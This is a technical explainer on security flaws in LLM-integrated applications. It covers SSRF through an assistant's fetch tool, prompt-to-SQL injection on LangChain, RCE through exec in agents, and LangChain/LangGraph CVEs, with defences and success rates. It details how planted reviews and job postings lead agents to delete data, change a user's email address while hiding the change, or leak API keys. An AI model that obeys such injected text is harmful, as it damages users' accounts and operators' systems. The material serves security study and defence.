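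### Familiar web attacks with a model in the middle

Most sinks, and the attacks on them, existed long before language models. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) identify eight classes of web attack that can now pass through a model. They found documented examples of five and constructed scenarios for the other three.

| Class of attack | What goes wrong at the sink | Basis |
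|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database engine runs a harmful query that the model wrote | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | A browser runs a script contained in the model's reply | Documented |
| Template injection | A program that builds pages or messages from templates runs code in the model's output | Documented |
| Command injection | A tool adds the model's text to an operating-system command | Documented |
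| Insecure direct object reference | A lookup returns a record without checking who asked for it | Documented |
| Cross-site request forgery | A malicious page makes the user's browser write a false entry into an assistant's memory | Constructed |
| XML external entity injection | An XML parser opens a file or address named in a document the model wrote | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | A server fetches an internal address that outsiders cannot reach | Constructed and tested |

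In nearly every vulnerability class, the flaw is in the sink, and the model is a new way for an attacker to reach it. In the documented case of insecure direct object reference, a shop's public chatbot looked up orders by number without checking whether the customer owned them. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and an attacker who asked about other people's orders got their email addresses and shipping details in its replies.

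The forged request is an exception because the attack can begin without prompt injection. The malicious page writes the false entry directly, and the model reads it in a later session. If the entry gives the wrong account for payments, the harm may come weeks after the user visited the page.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery on TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable website about concerts. Its assistant has one tool, meant for fetching event details and reviews, which makes the server request a given web address and returns the response. The same server runs an administrative service that can list and delete users. This service accepts requests only from the server itself, so outsiders can't reach it directly, but the assistant's tool can because its requests come from the server.

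The attacker can chat with the assistant and post text, such as a review, to the site. In four direct scenarios, the attacker types a request for the assistant to fetch an internal address:

- Port probing: find out whether a service is running on the server.
- Data leak: read the list of users, with their addresses and phone numbers.
- State change: delete a user or an event and report the result.
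- Blind request: trigger a similar change through an address that returns an empty response.

In the indirect scenario, the attacker hides the instruction in a concert review, and the assistant reads it when someone else asks about the concert.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. They used a plain system prompt that set no limits on addresses and a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack on every model. The table shows how many attacks out of ten succeeded for the direct attacks with the plain prompt and for the planted review with both prompts.

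| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Review, plain prompt | Review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
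| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool and the server were the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. The experiment mostly measured the second of the three probabilities, because the assistant fetched the planted review whenever someone asked about that concert's reviews and nothing in the application blocked the request that followed.

Five of the seven models made the state change all ten times, using a tool intended only for reading. The administrative service performs a deletion when it receives an ordinary request for a certain address, the kind a browser makes to open a page. A developer who classified the tool as read-only would have missed this, because what a tool can change depends on the systems it can reach as well as on its description.

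The planted review worked on only two models with the plain prompt. Successful attacks on Llama rose from six with that prompt to ten with the hardened one, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also changed the review, adding a false notice that the internal address was now on the permitted list. The comparison therefore can't establish their interpretation that hardening the prompt made the attack stronger. It does show that a list of permitted addresses can fail when it exists only as text in the prompt.

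The counts out of ten are also less informative than they look, because all ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation and the model could see its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave shorter and firmer refusals as the trials went on, and a model that had complied once may have been more likely to comply again. A score of ten out of ten could therefore be closer to one observation than to ten. Except in the blind scenario, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant also repeated the result in its reply, so a deletion it carried out but did not mention would count as a failure.

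Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not refine their messages against the models that refused. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of the messages, but in Anthropic's own test on a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against it. Later models may be harder to fool. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside organisation.

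## What happens when the ready-made LangChain database chatbot is attacked?

In 2023, a developer could use about ten lines of LangChain code to add a chatbot that answered questions using a company's database, without embeddings or a vector store. The model wrote a query in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. LangChain ran the query, so the model's output went directly to a sink.

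### How SQLDatabaseChain worked

Pedro, Castro and colleagues examined this chatbot in a 2023 preprint, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. Its central component, SQLDatabaseChain, handled each question in three steps:

1. LangChain filled a prompt template with the user's question and the database schema, which lists the tables and their columns. The model then wrote an SQL query.
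2. LangChain ran the query on the database.
3. LangChain added the resulting rows to the same prompt and called the model again to write the answer.

Suppose a user of a job site asks for the five highest-paying jobs in London. The model writes a query that selects the London postings, sorts them by salary and keeps the top five. The database returns five rows, from a product manager's job at 120,000 down to a frontend developer's at 80,000, and the model turns them into a list.

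The template had labelled fields for the question, the query, the result and the answer. LangChain stopped the model at the result field to keep it from making up the rows. The user's question and the database's rows went into the same text as the labels, so anyone who could type a question or add a record could write something that looked like a completed field.

The other default instructions were about writing correct SQL, such as using only columns that exist and limiting the number of rows. None of them told the model to leave the data unchanged.

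LangChain also offered an SQL agent, which could list the tables, run a query, read the result and then run another. LangChain described this loop in its documentation as the main difference between the agent and the chain. The chain ran only one query per question, which limited what an attacker could do with a planted record.

### Seven attacks on a job site

Pedro and colleagues built a small job site with a table of job postings and a table of users that included their email addresses and phone numbers. The chatbot ran on LangChain 0.0.189 and GPT-3.5, and its database account could read and change everything. The attacker could use the chatbot and submit job postings, but didn't know the site's code or table names. The attacker could easily find the table names, because nothing in LangChain stopped the model from revealing them to anyone who asked.

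The researchers ran each attack 30 times, on both the chain and the agent where possible.

| Attack | Prompt | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the users table | Default | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's phone number | Default | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole users table | Default | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the users table | Forbids changes | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's email address | Forbids reading other users' records | 100% | 100% |
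| Planted posting: tell users there are no jobs | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
| Planted posting: change a user's email address | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

For the three attacks on the default prompt, the attacker only had to type an SQL command or ask for the same thing in English. LangChain ran the resulting query with the site's own permissions, which made the chatbot a confused deputy.

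A rate of 100% here means that a finished attack worked reliably on one model. The researchers tried a prompt, looked at the reply and refined the prompt until it succeeded, so an attacker's first attempt might not have worked. They also set the model's randomness to its minimum, so the 30 runs were nearly repeats of the same run.

The team published a revised version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), at ICSE, a software engineering conference. For that version, they ran each attack 20 times on LangChain 0.1.0 and reported the same rates. They also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, whose code for turning questions into SQL was very similar to LangChain's.

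### Restrictions written into the prompt

Pedro and colleagues added the missing instruction, telling the model to run only queries that read data and to refuse any request to change it. With this addition, the model refused a simple attack that told it to ignore its instructions and delete the users table.

The successful attack exploited the form. The attacker claimed that the model had permission to delete tables, added a fake record of the same request being carried out, with the query, result and answer fields already filled in, and then repeated the request word for word. The model continued the pattern and wrote the deletion command again, and this time LangChain ran it.

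A second restriction was an instruction to the model to return only the logged-in user's records. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record whose user ID was both 1 and 2, which returned nothing. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition and returned the address. The application had the logged-in user's identity, but it relied on the model to enforce the rule.

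### How a job posting changed someone's email address

The last two attacks were indirect. In the simpler one, a job posting contained the false answer that there were no jobs. The chain repeated this to users every time. The agent did so in 60% of runs, and otherwise left the posting out or listed it with the other postings. Pedro and colleagues class this as a write violation, but every record stays intact, so it isn't data loss as defined here.

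The other planted posting did alter data. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker submits a job posting that begins with ordinary text. Next comes text in the agent's own format, suggesting that the agent has already answered the user's question. The posting then sets a new task, which is to change a certain user's email address, answer the original question and not mention this posting.
2. Someone else asks the chatbot for the descriptions of all job postings.
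3. The agent lists the tables and queries the descriptions. The database returns three rows, including the attacker's.
4. The model reads the rows and outputs a command to change the email address, which LangChain runs.
5. The agent queries the postings again and gives the user the two genuine descriptions.

The reply looks normal to the person who asked, and the victim may not have been using the site. The attacker can now request a password reset, receive it at the new address and take over the account.

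The chain was immune to this attack because it had already run its only query by the time the model read the posting. The planted text could still change the answer, but it couldn't trigger another query.

The agent was certain to retrieve the planted posting in this test because the table held only three postings and the user asked for all of them. On a site with thousands of postings, the agent might not fetch the planted one, since its query in the example was limited to ten rows.

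### The same attacks on seven models

Pedro and colleagues then tried the attacks on six more models. They left out the three attacks on the default prompt, which worked easily in every configuration. The table gives the results from the conference version.

| Model | Two direct attacks | Planted false answer | Planted email change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 33B | Chain and agent | Chain and agent | Succeeded |
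| PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B | Chain and agent | Chain and agent | Address changed, but not cleanly |
| Guanaco 65B | Chain | Chain | Not tested |
| Tulu 30B | Chain | Not tested | Not tested |

With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the agent changed the address in the victim's record but then either revealed the attack in its answer or kept repeating the update without answering. Guanaco and Tulu have gaps because neither could run the agent reliably, not because they resisted the attack.

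The preprint is inconsistent about which attack the researchers couldn't reproduce on GPT-4. This is the attack on another user's records in the text but the planted email change in the table. They resolve this in the conference version, where they report that all the attacks, including the email change, succeeded on GPT-4.

GPT-4 was the hardest model to attack and needed more complex prompts. Those prompts often confused the weaker models, so the researchers simplified most of them for those models. They therefore showed that each model could be attacked, but not how often identical prompts would succeed against each one. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later article by the same researchers, calls GPT-4's extra resistance incidental and advises against depending on it.

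### Five open-source applications

A job site built for an experiment may be easier to attack than software that people use. For the conference version, the researchers hired two security analysts to attack local copies of five open-source applications. Two used LangChain, one used LlamaIndex and two had custom code. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. They tried the direct deletion attack and both planted attacks, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 where the application worked with both.

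The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack in which the attack applied to the application. They had the most difficulty with the planted email change, partly because some applications cut off long query results.

The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write attack prompts, and allowed it 40 attempts at each combination. It succeeded in 11 of the 23. These were nine of the 11 combinations that used GPT-3.5 and two of the 12 that used GPT-4. The analysts also generally found GPT-4 harder to attack, but they succeeded in all 12 of its combinations.

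Two of the applications blocked some attacks in code. Dataherald rejected any query that would change data, which prevented both the direct deletion and the planted email change. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so a planted record couldn't trigger a second query. The analysts could still make both applications give false answers with planted records.

### Four defences

In the preprint, Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on an online bookshop with about two million reviews. The attacker planted text in a review. For the conference version, they replaced one defence, the read-only database account, with a check on the query. Developers have to set up accounts in the database itself, whereas the check could be part of LangChain. The table includes both defences.

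| Defence | How it works | Attacks stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | The database refuses commands that change data | All deletions and changes | Negligible |
| Query check | Code rejects any query that isn't a read | All deletions and changes | 0.7 ms |
| Query rewriting | Code narrows the query to the current user's rows | Reading other users' records | 1.87 ms |
| Preloading | The prompt already contains the user's own data, so the model needn't query for it | Reading other users' records | 0.7 ms |
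| Guard model | A second model checks the rows before the chatbot's model reads them | Both planted postings | 0.35 to 0.51 s |

No single defence stopped all seven attacks, but combining query rewriting, the guard, and either a read-only account or a query check would have. Preloading overlaps with rewriting but is weaker in one respect, because the model can still query the users table even though it no longer has to. A developer who relies on preloading should therefore also remove the model's access to that table.

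Query rewriting enforces the rule that the prompt failed to enforce. If user 5 persuades the model to write a query for everyone's email address, the code replaces the users table in that query with one containing only user 5's record, so the query returns only that user's address. This works however the attacker words the request, as long as the developer has listed every sensitive table and the right condition for each.

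The guard is a less certain defense because it is also a language model. In the conference version, a guard running on GPT-3.5 caught 55% of 60 malicious prompts when it was given only the database rows. It caught 88% when it was also given the user's question, and all 60 when it had to write a sentence of reasoning first. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. The researchers then tested a version of this guard on 1,120 prompts, many of them model-generated, and it caught 99.55%, missing about five.

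The analysts had written their prompts to fool the chatbots, not the guard. An attacker who knows about the guard can try to write text that fools both models, and Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that the guard is still vulnerable to injection.

The guard is also by far the slowest defence. In the preprint, it added 8% to 20% to the time a question took. The conference version puts a small, fast classifier in front of it, so the larger model checks only the rows the classifier passes. This cut the total time for the 60 malicious prompts from 147 seconds to 64. But harmless rows still go through both checks, so the classifier saves no time on ordinary questions.

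### Why read-only access still permits disclosure

A database account has a list of permitted operations for each table. A read-only account can run SELECT, the SQL command for reading, but not the commands that change or delete records. The database engine enforces these limits whatever the attacker tells the model. They don't stop an attacker from reading other users' data in a table the account can read, because a query for one's own email address and a query for everybody's are both SELECT commands on the same table.

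| What the model's query does | Full permissions | Read-only | Read-only with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the users table | Table lost | Refused | Refused |
| Changes another user's email address | Address changed | Refused | Refused |
| Reads every user's email address | All disclosed | All disclosed | Only the user's own returned |
| Reads a planted job posting | Text reaches the model | Text reaches the model | Text reaches the model |

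A direct attacker can read the disclosed records in the reply, while an indirect one still needs a way to get them out.

PostgreSQL, the database on the job site, can restrict access to individual rows as well as tables, but it can apply a user's limits only if the request identifies that user, and often the request doesn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Agents Under Attack* that many of these assistants connect through one shared account that can read far more than most of their users are allowed to.

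Even rules on individual records may not be enough to protect them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tax database that reveals only totals. A user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except the north, where there is only one taxpayer. The difference between the two answers is that person's tax bill, although the user never asked for it directly.

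*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a database assistant whose model writes the query and the code for analysing the results but never processes the data itself. Text planted in the database therefore can't influence the model, but the design doesn't prevent disclosure, because the user still receives the results.

### Database agents in 2026

The job-site rates are out of date because LangChain has since replaced both the chain and the agent, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian still used the study as their documented case of SQL injection in August 2026, but their own experiment covered web requests.

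Wang and colleagues tested newer models on different software. They attacked four open-source database agents and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. They also compared four models on one of the open-source agents, DB-GPT. Query injection was the attack most like the planted job posting. The attacker hides SQL in a record or a column's description, and the agent copies it into its next query. In another attack, reconstruction, they used a series of permitted queries to work out protected records, as in the tax example.

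| System | Query injection | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% | 28% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 16% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 32% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 44% |
| BigQuery | 24% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 0% |

These rates are lower than those from 2023, but the two studies measured different things. Pedro and colleagues refined each attack until it worked and then repeated it. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 versions of each attack in advance and did not adjust them in response to the results. An attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed more often than the table shows. With 25 versions, each success adds four percentage points, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by only one success on query injection.

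An attack also counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply, so the 48% success rate does not measure how often data was deleted or stolen.

Changing the model shifted the risk between types of attack more than it removed it. Averaged over the six attacks meant to make DB-GPT do something unauthorised, the success rate was 41% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 21–23% with the other three models. But two of those three were more vulnerable than DeepSeek to query injection.

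Databricks Genie Code blocked nearly all of the unauthorised actions, often citing a policy it had to follow, but it was much easier to mislead. When the attacker planted a document that contradicted the real data or policy, Genie Code gave the attacker's answer in 80% of cases, and BigQuery did so in 84% to 88%. Those answers were wrong, but no data leaked or changed.

### LangChain's current SQL example

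LangChain's Python tutorial *Build a SQL agent* still teaches developers to build a database chatbot. It uses Chinook, a sample database for a digital media store with tables of customers, employees and invoices. In *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)*, Martin and Yeung (2024) found that an earlier version of the Chinook example let a user delete the contents of the employee table just by asking.

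The current tutorials add protections that the 2023 chain lacked, but the Python and JavaScript versions differ.

| Protection | SQLDatabaseChain, 2023 | Python, 2026 | JavaScript, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt forbids changes to data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code rejects changes to data | No | No | Yes |
| Code limits which tables the model can read | No | No | No |

In the Python version, the query tool runs whatever SQL the model gives it, over an ordinary read-write connection. Another tool has a model check each query first for common mistakes, such as joining tables on the wrong columns, but not for harmful commands. The tool that describes a table also returns three of its rows, so a planted record could reach the model before the agent runs any query of its own.

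The main barrier to deletion is thus an instruction in the system prompt, the kind of restriction that Pedro and colleagues bypassed in 2023. Their result doesn't show how often such an instruction would fail with GPT-6.1 Sol, the OpenAI model in the tutorial's code. The query tool also never commits its changes, so Python's SQLite module would undo an update or the deletion of individual rows when the connection closes. But the module applies a command to delete a whole table immediately, so closing the connection wouldn't undo it.

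LangChain acknowledges these limits in its tutorial. It warns that the tools are "not intended to be secure or used in production" and advises developers to give the database account as few permissions as possible, which will "mitigate, though not eliminate" the risk. The tutorial's optional last step shows how to make the agent wait for a person to approve each query.

The JavaScript version of LangChain checks the query in code before running it. It accepts only a single statement that begins with SELECT, and rejects any query containing words such as "delete" or "drop". This check is crude, since it would also block a search for a song with "drop" in its title, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the query has no row limit, the code adds one of five rows, though the model can set a higher limit.

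Older applications won't get these changes automatically. According to Render, a cloud hosting company, in May 2026 LangChain stopped maintaining the package that contains its earlier ready-made database tools, so it will get no more fixes.

Neither current tutorial restricts what data the chatbot can read. If a developer turned either one into a public chatbot without limiting the database account's access, the code would not stop a customer from asking for other customers' records.

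## When can injected text run code or read an application's secrets?

A database account limits what an SQL query can do, whoever wrote the query. Code that runs inside the application can do much more, including opening the application's files, using its passwords and connecting to other computers. Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's server.

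Attackers can get that far, or at least read the application's secrets, in three ways:

- A tool runs code that the model writes, as the developer intended, and injected text changes what the model writes.
- A bug in the framework lets data from a user or a model act as an object or a command, which no developer intended.
- The server accepts code or file requests directly from outsiders, so the attacker never has to fool a model.

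### From a question about a spreadsheet to Python's exec function

In 2023, LangChain offered an agent that answered questions about a table by having the model write Python code. The code used pandas, a Python library that holds tables in objects called dataframes. Suppose a company loads its sales figures from a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet, and a user asks for the average order in March. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, traced what happens next through LangChain's source code:

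1. The developer has called `create_csv_agent`, which in turn calls `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`. This sets up an agent with a prompt template and a tool for running Python.
2. The agent puts the user's question into the template and sends it to the model.
3. The model replies with Python code, which the agent passes to the tool.
4. The tool passes the code to `exec`, a built-in function that runs whatever text it receives as a program.

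For the sales question, the code picks out the March rows and averages them. Nothing between the model and `exec` checked that the code was related to the table. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could get LangChain's agent to run code of their choice just by asking it to.

The tool calls `exec` inside the application's own process, so the model's code runs with the application's permissions. It can read every file that the application can read, as well as the environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Most of the applications that Liu and colleagues looked at kept their OpenAI API keys there. Anyone who steals an API key can use the paid service at the owner's expense. The server may also hold the application's source code, including its prompts, and login details for other machines.

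The attacks in this study were direct, but an instruction that a customer planted in a table cell could work the same way if the agent prints that cell.

### How LLMSmith finds paths to dangerous functions

Liu and colleagues built a program called LLMSmith to automatically find paths from user input to code execution. They defined a vulnerable function as one that accepts a user's input, involves a language model, and eventually runs code taken from the input or the model's reply. A call chain is the sequence of function calls that leads from accepting the input to running the code.

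LLMSmith works backwards from a function that runs code or system commands, such as `exec`. It searches the framework's files for that name and identifies which functions in those files call `exec`. It then searches for the names of those functions, and repeats the process until it reaches one meant for application developers. This way it analyses only a few files at a time.

Some calls don't name the function they run. LangChain's agent, for example, runs whichever tool the developer has given it, so the name of the Python tool's method doesn't appear in the agent's code. LLMSmith uses the relationships between classes to identify the functions being called, and did so for six of the eight such calls in the study.

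The search of 11 frameworks took about 44 seconds and found 51 call chains. PyCG, the general-purpose analysis tool that LLMSmith builds on, found 13 on its own and still had no results for LangChain or LlamaIndex after a day.

A call chain shows that one function can end up calling another, but not that an attacker controls the data reaching the last function. LLMSmith doesn't track that data, so the researchers checked each of the 51 chains by hand and could make 44 run code of their choice. Many of these chains shared a flaw, so the final count was 20 vulnerabilities in ten of the 11 frameworks. The exception was Auto-GPT, which ran the model's code in a separate container.

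The researchers received credit for 13 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Six scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities with a prompt, while the other three needed a file or a web request.

LangChain had five of the vulnerabilities. Three were in the agents for CSV files, pandas tables and tables in Spark, a system for large datasets. The fourth was in PALChain, a chain that solved maths problems by having the model write Python. The fifth was in a function that loaded prompts from files, and other researchers had found it first.

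Other frameworks were harder to attack, sometimes by accident. PandasAI put the user's question into a long template, and the model often failed to act on a short malicious request inside it. PandasAI also blocked certain words and functions in the model's code. The researchers had to override the template with prompt injection and then reach the blocked functions through other Python features. LlamaIndex fixed its vulnerability after a report, but the researchers bypassed the fix with a third-party library.

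### Attacks on 51 selected applications

To see whether these flaws mattered in practice, Liu and colleagues attacked public web applications. They searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions and found 453 code repositories. From these they obtained 24 working applications that used a vulnerable function and had a public website. They found another 27 by searching app directories and social networks for similar descriptions, but did not have the source code for these.

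A model that can't run code may invent a plausible result, which would look like a successful attack. LLMSmith therefore first gave each application three tasks that models of the time could not do without running code, such as computing the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a random string. Twenty applications got at least two right.

| Result of the attack | Source code available (24) | Source code unavailable (27) | Total (51) |
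|---|---|---|---|
| Server ran the attacker's code | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Attacker gained lasting control of the server | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Attacker gained full administrator rights | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Database ran the attacker's SQL | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows overlap, so the attacks succeeded on a total of 17 applications, or a third of the sample. The researchers chose applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so this share is not an estimate for LangChain applications in general. The sample also included 13 applications that were broken and ten that couldn't run code. Of the 20 applications that passed the test for running code, 16 ran the attacker's code on the server.

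Seven of the 16 needed no special technique. Another seven needed prompt injection to override the application's instructions or the model's refusals, and two needed code written to get past a filter. The attacks failed on two other applications because they ran the model's code in the user's browser, where it couldn't reach the server.

An attacker who controls the server can also harm other users. Liu and colleagues edited the main program file in local copies of vulnerable applications so that later users received replies written by the attacker. Such an edit could also collect data that users entered, including their own API keys. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which affects one conversation, the edit lasts until someone repairs the file.

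LangChain could not fix the dataframe agents by removing `exec`, because their purpose is to run the model's code. It later moved them and PALChain from the main package to a separate one, `langchain-experimental`. The function that creates a dataframe agent now raises an error unless the developer turns on the `allow_dangerous_code` option. This makes the risk hard to overlook, but once the option is on, the model's code still runs inside the application without isolation.

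### Bugs that turn data into commands

Bugs in the framework can put developers at risk even if they never install a code-running tool. LangChain disclosed the five bugs below between November 2025 and March 2026. The first three affect LangGraph, the runtime beneath LangChain's current agents.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Possible loss | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | Data that the application saves in a checkpoint | Attacker's code runs | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
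| CVE-2025-67644 | Field names in a search of saved checkpoints | Disclosure of other users' conversations | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | The contents of a stored checkpoint | Attacker's code runs | langgraph 1.0.10, if the developer turns on strict mode |
| CVE-2025-68664 | Data that the application saves and reloads, including parts of a model's reply | Disclosure of API keys and other secrets | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
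| CVE-2026-34070 | A prompt configuration that the application loads | Disclosure of files on the server | langchain-core 1.2.22 |

Prompt injection has a clear role only in CVE-2025-68664.

### How a model's reply could reveal an API key

Applications often save an object, such as a chat message, as text (serialisation) and rebuild it later (deserialisation). LangChain saves its objects as dictionaries, which are sets of named values, and marks them with a reserved name, `lc`. Its loading function rebuilds objects from dictionaries that have this marker and leaves other dictionaries as they are.

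An ordinary dictionary might contain the same marker, by chance or because an attacker put it there. The saving functions should have labelled any such dictionary as plain data (called escaping), but they didn't. LangChain could therefore treat an attacker's dictionary as one of its own objects.

One kind of saved object stands for a secret. It holds the name of an environment variable, and the loading function replaced it with the variable's value. Until the fix, LangChain did this by default. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, explains how a prompt could exploit it:

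1. Injected text gets the model to produce a reply whose metadata fields include a dictionary with the marker and the name of a secret.
2. The application saves the reply and reloads it during routine work, such as streaming events or keeping a chat history.
3. The loading function replaces the dictionary with the secret.
4. The application returns the reloaded data to the attacker, for example as part of the message history.

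An indirect attacker, who can't see the reply, could still get the secret out by making the dictionary describe an object that connects to Amazon's AI service. Creating this object sent a web request to an address given in the dictionary, with a header that could hold the secret. An attacker running a server at that address could then read the secret.

An application was at risk only if it used an affected feature. LangChain's advisory, which Corgea reproduces in *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, lists 12. They include message histories, some caches and the first version of LangChain's event streaming, but not the second. LangChain describes metadata in model replies as the most common route of attack.

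It is unclear how easily an attacker could use that route, because neither LangChain nor Cyata reports how often a model can be made to produce such a dictionary in the right field. LangChain's worked example puts the dictionary directly into the data, without using a model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 9.3 for the flaw, which rates its severity, not how often prompt injection would succeed.

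The confirmed loss was the disclosure of secrets. Cyata also looked for a way to run code but found only part of one. An attacker could make LangChain rebuild a prompt template in Jinja2, a format that can contain Python code. Loading the template did not run the code, but it would run if the application later filled in the template.

LangChain added the missing escaping and changed three defaults. The loading function now rebuilds only classes on an approved list, doesn't read secrets from environment variables, and rejects Jinja2 templates. Developers can override each default, but only explicitly. LangChain also fixed a similar flaw in its JavaScript version.

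The first fix left an attacker's dictionary another way to avoid the escaping, because of an error in how LangChain recognised its marker for secrets. GitLab describes a later release that corrected the error.

### LangGraph's saved checkpoints

LangGraph saves a copy of an application's state, called a checkpoint, at each step. It normally stores checkpoints in MessagePack, a binary format. Older versions switched to JSON if the state contained an invalid text character that MessagePack couldn't store. Their JSON loader could rebuild an object by calling any Python function named in the data, with arguments that also came from the data.

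To exploit this flaw, CVE-2025-64439, an attacker had to get both the invalid character and a dictionary naming a function into the same checkpoint. LangGraph's advisory, published as OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), demonstrates the attack with two requests. The first saves the dictionary. The second is harmless but makes LangGraph reload the checkpoint, which runs a system command.

LangGraph's advisory doesn't mention prompt injection. In the demonstration, the dictionary arrives as structured input. If a retrieved document quoted it, LangGraph would save the quotation as ordinary text, which does nothing when reloaded. Prompt injection could help an attacker if the application converted a model's reply into structured data before saving it, for instance by parsing it as JSON. The fixed version calls only functions on an approved list.

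CVE-2025-67644 is an ordinary SQL injection that doesn't involve a model. Applications that keep checkpoints in a SQLite database can search them by field, for example for a user ID equal to "alice". LangGraph sent the value ("alice") separately from the query, which is safe, but inserted the field name ("user ID") into the query itself. Anyone who could choose the field name could add a condition that is always true and retrieve everyone's checkpoints.

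*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes a company assistant for personnel matters that lets employees look up their own past conversations. With this flaw, one employee could read everyone else's conversations. The flaw is exploitable only if the company runs its own server with the SQLite component, offers a way to search the history, and lets users supply the field names. LangChain's hosted service doesn't use this component.

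LangChain argues in OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) that people who can choose field names would usually have permission to query the database anyway. But it concedes that the flaw defeats any filter meant to keep users' data apart, such as the one the company in Tokarev's example relied on.

The search could also lead to code execution. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined it with CVE-2026-28277, a flaw in the loader for the MessagePack format. The attack has three steps:

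1. The attacker sends a field name containing SQL that adds an invented row to the search results.
2. The row contains a checkpoint written by the attacker, which names a Python function and an argument for it.
3. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and calls the function, which can run any system command.

The invented row exists only in the search results, so the attacker doesn't need permission to write to the database. LangGraph's advisory on the loader, published as GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), describes a narrower danger. It assumes that the attacker can already change stored checkpoints, and it reports no practical way to exploit existing deployments. The two accounts differ largely because LangChain had fixed the SQLite search in December 2025, three months before it published the advisory. By then, Porat's attack worked only on installations that had not been updated.

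The update only partly fixes the loader flaw. By default, the updated loader still rebuilds types the developer has not approved and only records a warning. Developers must turn on strict mode to block these types.

### Reading files through a shared prompt

The last flaw in the table, CVE-2026-34070, affects applications that load prompts from configuration files. A configuration can name another file that contains sample questions and answers. Tokarev found that LangChain would open any JSON, YAML or plain text file the configuration named, anywhere on the server. Passwords and access keys are often stored in these formats.

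On a site where users share prompts, an attacker could exploit this by uploading a useful-looking prompt whose "examples" are a file of credentials on the server. When someone uses the prompt, LangChain reads the credentials and puts them where the examples should be. The attacker then needs a way to see them, such as getting the model to repeat its prompt. An instruction in a retrieved document couldn't start this attack, because the application doesn't load documents as configurations.

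An application that loads only its own prompts, doesn't let users choose search fields and avoids the 12 affected features would not have been exposed to the file, secret or conversation flaws. Tokarev's claim that these flaws could drain data from "any enterprise LangChain deployment" is therefore too broad.

### Langflow servers that outsiders can attack directly

Langflow is an open-source program, now published by IBM, for building agents and RAG applications by dragging and connecting components. It runs as a web server and often holds keys to models and databases. In 2026, attackers exploited several Langflow flaws by sending requests directly to the server. These attacks don't depend on the model following injected instructions, so they are not evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds.

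Several of the flaws involve one web address on the server, which checks Python code that users write for their own components. Langflow checked the code by passing it to `exec`, the same function that LangChain's dataframe agent used. The problem has come back repeatedly:

- In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that a request to this address could run an attacker's code.
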